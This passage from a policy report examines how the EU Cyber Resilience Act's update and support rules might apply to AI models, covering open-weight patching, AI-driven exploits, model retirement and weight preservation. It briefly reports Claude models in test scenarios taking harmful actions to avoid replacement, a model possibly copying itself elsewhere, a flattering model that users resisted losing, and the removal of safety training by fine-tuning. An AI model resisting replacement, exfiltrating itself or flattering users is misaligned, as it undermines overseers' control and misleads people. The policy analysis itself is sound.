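The provider of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but it can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. Some users will never hear of the correction. Others have fine-tuned the old version and would have to repeat that work on the new one.

The Act's rule that manufacturers aren't responsible for updates users fail to install is reasonable for a hospital that runs an open-weight model to summarise letters. If the provider publishes a version that better resists prompt injection and tells the hospital about it, the hospital can test and install it, and has good reason to. But the rule is reasonable only if users hear about updates, and the Act's requirements on automatic updates don't apply to products meant mainly as components of other products, as many open-weight models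 would be. At the least, a provider that wants to rely on the rule should keep a public list of flaws and let users subscribe to warnings.

The rule suits deliberate misuse much less well. People who neglect to update a router seldom want it to be insecure, but someone who uses a model to write malware may keep the old version because it has the flaw. They can also delete any filter that comes with the weights, or fine-tune away the provider's safety training. It would then make little sense to excuse the provider because the user didn't update, since no update could have worked. The provider's best chance to prevent this kind of harm is before release, when it can still change the training data or decide not to publish the weights.

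### When an unchanged product becomes exploitable

A product can also become less secure without being changed. This is the central argument of *Certifying Ghosts*, in which Mayoral-Vilches examines AI as a tool for attacking other products, not the flaws of AI products themselves. In one of his examples, a network camera whose software never changes goes on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, as the Act requires. Soon afterwards, an AI agent finds a flaw that was there all along, at a cost of perhaps $100 per attempt. The Act calls for a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification to the product, so the arrival of a better attack tool doesn't trigger one.

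He also argues that manufacturers can no longer patch fast enough. In a dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 days in 2021 and zero in 2025, which means at least half of the 2025 vulnerabilities had an exploit by the day they were disclosed.

As Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, these figures cover only vulnerabilities that someone exploited, which are now under 1% of the total, and most of the fall came before AI agents were capable of much. The data therefore show that attackers have become faster, but not that AI is the cause. His evidence on agents includes a 2024 experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 7% figure gives little reassurance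 about current ones.

The Act requires manufacturers to keep testing after the first assessment, for the whole support period, and the tests must be "effective" as well as regular. Under the final guidance, they must also keep up with new threats, and Orrick adds that their frequency should suit the product's risk. If attackers start using AI agents to search cameras for flaws, a manufacturer that keeps running its 2027 tests is probably not complying. Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities "without delay", which is stricter than the scheduled patching that *Certifying Ghosts* criticises.

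This reply answers the claim that the Act takes no account of attackers' growing abilities, but not the point about speed. A duty to test helps only if the manufacturer finds the flaw before attackers do, which increasingly means testing with AI agents as good as the attackers'. No rule or standard yet specifies this. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the EU had not yet formally listed any of the technical standards that manufacturers could use to show compliance.

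Mayoral-Vilches would go further and have AI agents defend products continuously. In his tests, such a defender cut the share of objectives an attacking agent achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robot lawn mower. His company, Alias Robotics, sells the defender and ran the controlled evaluations itself, so the results justify independent trials more than a new legal duty. The easier first step is to interpret "effective" tests as including up-to-date AI tools.

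His argument also applies to AI models, although he doesn't extend it to them. A model's weights can stay the same while people invent new jailbreaks, and a safety test from the day of release provides little evidence about attacks invented later. The provider of a hosted model can test it against each new technique and add a filter within days. Users of a downloaded model can still learn from repeated testing that their copy has become unsafe, but someone has to keep paying for the tests, and the users have to act on the results.

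## How long should a model be maintained, and what is owed when it is retired?

Providers usually retire a hosted model one to three years after release, while the Cyber Resilience Act normally requires at least five years of support. Providers decide when people have to stop using a hosted model, so this gap doesn't prove that five years would be too long for AI, but it suggests that a rule modelled on the Act would have to cover access as well as repairs.

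### How long models last

Eight models from three companies have had these lifetimes on their providers' own APIs:

| Model | Released | Retirement announced | Retirement date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months | 6 months |
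| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | over 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 4 weeks |
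| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 months | 2 weeks |

The retirement dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's Gemini API release notes. The dates for the last two models come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notes.

The longest-lived of these models, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, lasted only two-thirds of five years. Most lasted less than two years. Some of Google's retirements seem to follow a fixed schedule. In Google Cloud's published version list, both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted exactly one year.

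OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. Previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually about a year after release.

Providers can break or change these promises. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for the remaining general versions of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1, which is half its stated minimum. It cited no safety or compliance concern on its deprecation page. On 18 September 2026, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

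### When expected use ends

Under the Act, a product expected to be in use for less than five years needs support only for that long. A provider could therefore argue that 16 months of support is enough for a model that will run for 16 months. This argument is circular, since people stop using the model after 16 months only because the provider switches it off.

Recital 60's example of subscription software partly supports the provider's position, because use of that software ends with the subscription. But a subscriber knows the expiry date when paying and can often renew. OpenAI did not announce an end date for the first version of GPT-4o until almost two years after its release, and customers could not keep it available by continuing to pay the ordinary price.

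GPT-4o provides some better evidence of how long people keep using a model when they have a choice. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes a switch that came with little notice and that users couldn't refuse. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o came back for paying subscribers, some of whom had told the company they needed more time to move their work to another model.

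OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT 15 days later. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, chatbots they had set up for particular jobs. The last general API versions are due to run until 14 January 2027.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that, by the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users still picked GPT-4o on any given day. This suggests that most people move on when they have a newer model, though it is weaker evidence if the figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, including free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of a few hundred million people is a few hundred thousand.

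The protesters had different reasons for wanting to keep it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that 27% expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other users had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building their work around its outputs, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger set of posts and identified the handling of the transition as a separate theme, including notice periods and whether the replacements were ready. Both studies describe people who protested, so they can't be used to estimate how common such views were among all users.

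*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief at the loss of an attachment, rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That seems too sweeping, since users also complained about disrupted work. But attachment makes users' wishes a less reliable guide to how long a model should last. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If the law based support periods on how long users want to keep a model, a provider would have to support a flattering model for longer.

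### Repair, availability and preservation

A rule could require a provider to fix a model's flaws while people use it, to keep the model available, or to preserve its weights so that someone can run it again. The Act requires the first of these. That is usually enough for a router, because the owner still has a working router after the manufacturer stops supporting it.

A repair duty alone could lead providers to retire hosted models sooner. Article 13(8) doesn't require manufacturers to keep a service running, and a hosted model stops working for everyone when the provider ends access. Suppose the Act's duties applied to such a model until 2031, and in 2028 a researcher found a flaw that was expensive to fix. The provider could retire the model that week instead, leaving no users to protect.

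Preserving weights costs much less than keeping a model available, but it doesn't help a customer unless somebody also runs the model. Anthropic has promised more preservation than other developers. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic doesn't promise to act on those preferences.

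Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, and the company hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is model welfare, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement could affect. The Act's support rules protect users and networks from insecure products, and none of them is based on anything like the last two reasons.

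Anthropic says it still has to retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. This is plausible because a provider has to keep computers ready for each model even if few people use it.

The company later made an exception for Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chatbot can still use the model after its formal retirement, and developers can request access through the API. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter in response to its request for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for every model.

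Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects even to the promise to keep weights. If a model turned out to be very dangerous, someone might steal its weights, or the model might copy itself elsewhere, so the company should be free to delete them. This is a good argument for an exception in the most serious cases, but not for deleting the weights of ordinary models. The promise also lapses if Anthropic closes, which is when somebody else would most need to take over the weights.

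### Access for researchers

Researchers often need to rerun an old model to check a published result. Johnson and Obradovich (2024) argue in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Nature Communications) that companies and policymakers should balance developers' reasonable interest in restricting outdated models against the value of preserving them for research. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recounts that Johnson and Obradovich had been unable to resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

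vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* describes their proposals. Policymakers could make sure that developers face no penalties for offering outdated models. Developers could put an old model back online on request, at the user's expense. A public body or another third party could host many old models and so reduce the cost of each, or developers could release the weights openly.

The essay gives three reasons to doubt that much of this would work. Only well-funded users could pay, a company could turn away a journalist investigating it, and demand might be too low to sustain a separate host. These objections are fair, but the on-request proposal is closer to current practice than they suggest. OpenAI's deprecation page says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, and Anthropic intends to grant requests for Opus 3 liberally, though either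 company can still refuse.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. The figure is probably higher now, because the study counted GPT-4o, its second most mentioned model, as having no retirement date. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports a faster loss, with ten of the fifteen models in its study from May and June 2026 gone by 17 August.

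These researchers need occasional access to an unchanged model more than they need repairs. A security update might even spoil the comparison they want to make.

### A fixed minimum period

Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how the Act's support rules would apply to retiring AI models, so this report has to infer the effects of each possible rule from the Act and from what providers do now. The simplest rule would copy the Act's five-year minimum and require providers to keep each model available for that time, so that they couldn't escape the minimum by ending access.

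For a consumer chatbot, this would be expensive and would do little for most users. Anthropic's deprecation page lists 18 model versions as running and 20 as retired. All 20 came out in 2023 or later, so the rule would have kept them running until at least 2028. Based on the company's own account of its costs, that would roughly double the expense of keeping models available.

Long support could also keep weaker models in use. An old model may make more mistakes than its successor or resist prompt injection less well, and defending it leaves engineers less time to work on the newer one. The rule could limit this by requiring access only for existing customers, though the provider would still pay to run the old models. Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before in September 2026.

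The case for a long minimum is much stronger where a customer has tested its product with one particular model version. Suppose a company makes hospital software that summarises X-ray reports using one fixed version of a hosted model, and validates it with documented tests showing that it is accurate enough for that use. (The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so this example tests the idea and not the current law.) If the company chose the model a year after its release and then spent 18 months on validation, a typical hosted model would be retired before the product went on sale. Under a five-year rule, hospitals could use the product for two and a half years before the company had to change the model.

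An open-weight model stays available because users have their own copies. A fixed minimum support period would still require five years of testing, warnings and corrected weights. A large company could manage this, but a university group that earns no revenue from its model might decide not to publish it. The Act's lighter treatment of non-commercial open-source software would be worth copying here.

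### A period based on expected use

The first difficulty in applying the Act's approach to AI models is deciding what the product is. People may expect to use a chatbot app for many years without expecting the model behind it to stay the same. If the app is the product, the provider could support it for its whole life while replacing the model several times, which is roughly what happens now.

The rule works better for the hospital software, because the software's expected use is a measure that the model's provider doesn't control. If hospitals will use the product for eight years, somebody has to make sure that a suitable model exists for eight years. But the provider of a general-purpose model may not know that the hospital product exists, and binding the provider to every customer's plans would be unreasonable. A contract for dedicated capacity seems a better way to get that long a commitment.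 Otherwise, the software company could follow the advice of Wolfrath and colleagues, who recommend open-weight models with archived weights for work such as regulatory submissions.

Expected use is hardest to estimate for an open-weight model. Copies may run for decades, and the provider often doesn't know who has them. If support had to last as long as anyone used the model, it would never end, so the rule would need to be based on typical users, as it is in the Act.

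To avoid circular reasoning, regulators would need evidence other than retirement dates. They could ask how many customers still used a model when its provider announced the retirement, or how long people run comparable open-weight models that nobody can switch off. They should be wary of relying on competitors' support periods, which could be as circular for AI models as for video doorbells.

### A declared end date with notice

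A provider could instead tell customers, when they start using a model, the month and year until which it will remain available. This option would change current practice least. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates are already close to it, although they usually guarantee only about a year. The date would have to be binding, with an exception for serious safety problems.

If OpenAI had told ChatGPT users in advance when it would remove GPT-4o in August 2025, they could have saved their work and tried the replacement while the old model was still available. Notice wouldn't have prevented the attachment that many of them felt to GPT-4o.

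The medical company would benefit most from seeing the retirement date before it chose a model, because it could then reject one that would become unavailable during validation. Any later notice would have to be long enough to test the replacement, and 60 days looks far too short. VKTR, a technology news site, lists retesting old prompts and workflows among the immediate costs of moving to a newer model.

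Customers also have to use the notice well. The Australian Government's *Statement 40* requires its agencies to plan the shutdown of their AI systems, analyse what depends on them and find any alternatives needed to keep services going. An agency that learns two weeks beforehand that a model will be retired can't do much of this.

The Act's approach fits open-weight models best. The provider would declare how long it will test the model, publish warnings and offer corrected weights. After that, people could keep using their copies at their own ris, as owners of old routers do. But if the rule required only a declared date, a provider could comply by offering one month of support. The rule therefore needs a minimum support period, even if the minimum for most hosted models is much shorter than five years.

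### Replacement by the latest model

Article 13(10) allows a free upgrade to replace fixes to older versions, and Google already does something similar. Since 1 December 2026, it has automatically redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and billed them at the newer model's rates.

For most chatbot users, a better model at no extra cost is a good deal. The people who protested the removal of GPT-4o would disagree, but a few months of overlap between the old and new models would help many of them.

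The upgrade may cost developers money even if list prices stay the same. Releasebot's copy of Google's notes shows that Gemini 4 Argon and its replacement have the same standard price per unit of text. But the replacement can produce more text while it reasons, which makes some requests slower and more expensive. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro also requires some customers to change their code. A court might well count those changes as adjustments to the customers' software environment, and Article 13(10) applies only if users don't have to pay for such adjustments.

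Retesting is often the larger cost, and Article 13(10) doesn't mention it. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complains that a replacement gave false answers 90% of the time on a simple task that the retiring model had handled reliably. This is a single complaint about a preview model, but it shows why a customer can't assume that a more capable model will do the same job.

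For the hospital software, automatic replacement could be worse than no replacement. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error, so the software company would notice at once. If the provider redirected the requests instead, the hospital would keep receiving summaries, but from a model that nobody had validated for that product. A latest-version rule for AI should therefore let customers refuse redirection. It also shouldn't let the provider end support for the old version just by offering a new one if retesting would be expensive.

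Users of an open-weight model can decide whether to switch to a new version, but it may need more powerful computers or have a more restrictive licence. The provider could reasonably stop correcting an old version when its successor runs on the same equipment under the same terms, as long as it still warns users of the old version about serious flaws.

### Releasing the weights at retirement

A provider could publish a hosted model's weights when it retires the model, by analogy with recital 61's suggestion about source code. The medical company could then run the same version on its own computers, and researchers could repeat old experiments without anyone's permission.

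The provider could never take published weights back, even if someone later discovered that the model could help with a serious crime. Publishing a camera's source code mainly endangers people who own or connect to that camera, whereas a model's weights could help someone harm people who have never used the model. The vale.rocks essay adds that an old model may still reveal techniques that competitors could use, and that ordinary computers might not be able to run it anyway.

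The recital's other option, a confidential transfer to another company, suits most hosted models better. A provider could license the weights to a specialist host, which would run the model for customers who still needed it, keep the filters in place and agree to shut it down if a serious danger emerged. The weights could still leak, and customers would have to pay enough to make the business worthwhile. But the arrangement could continue after the provider closed and, unlike publication, would leave someone able to withdraw the model.
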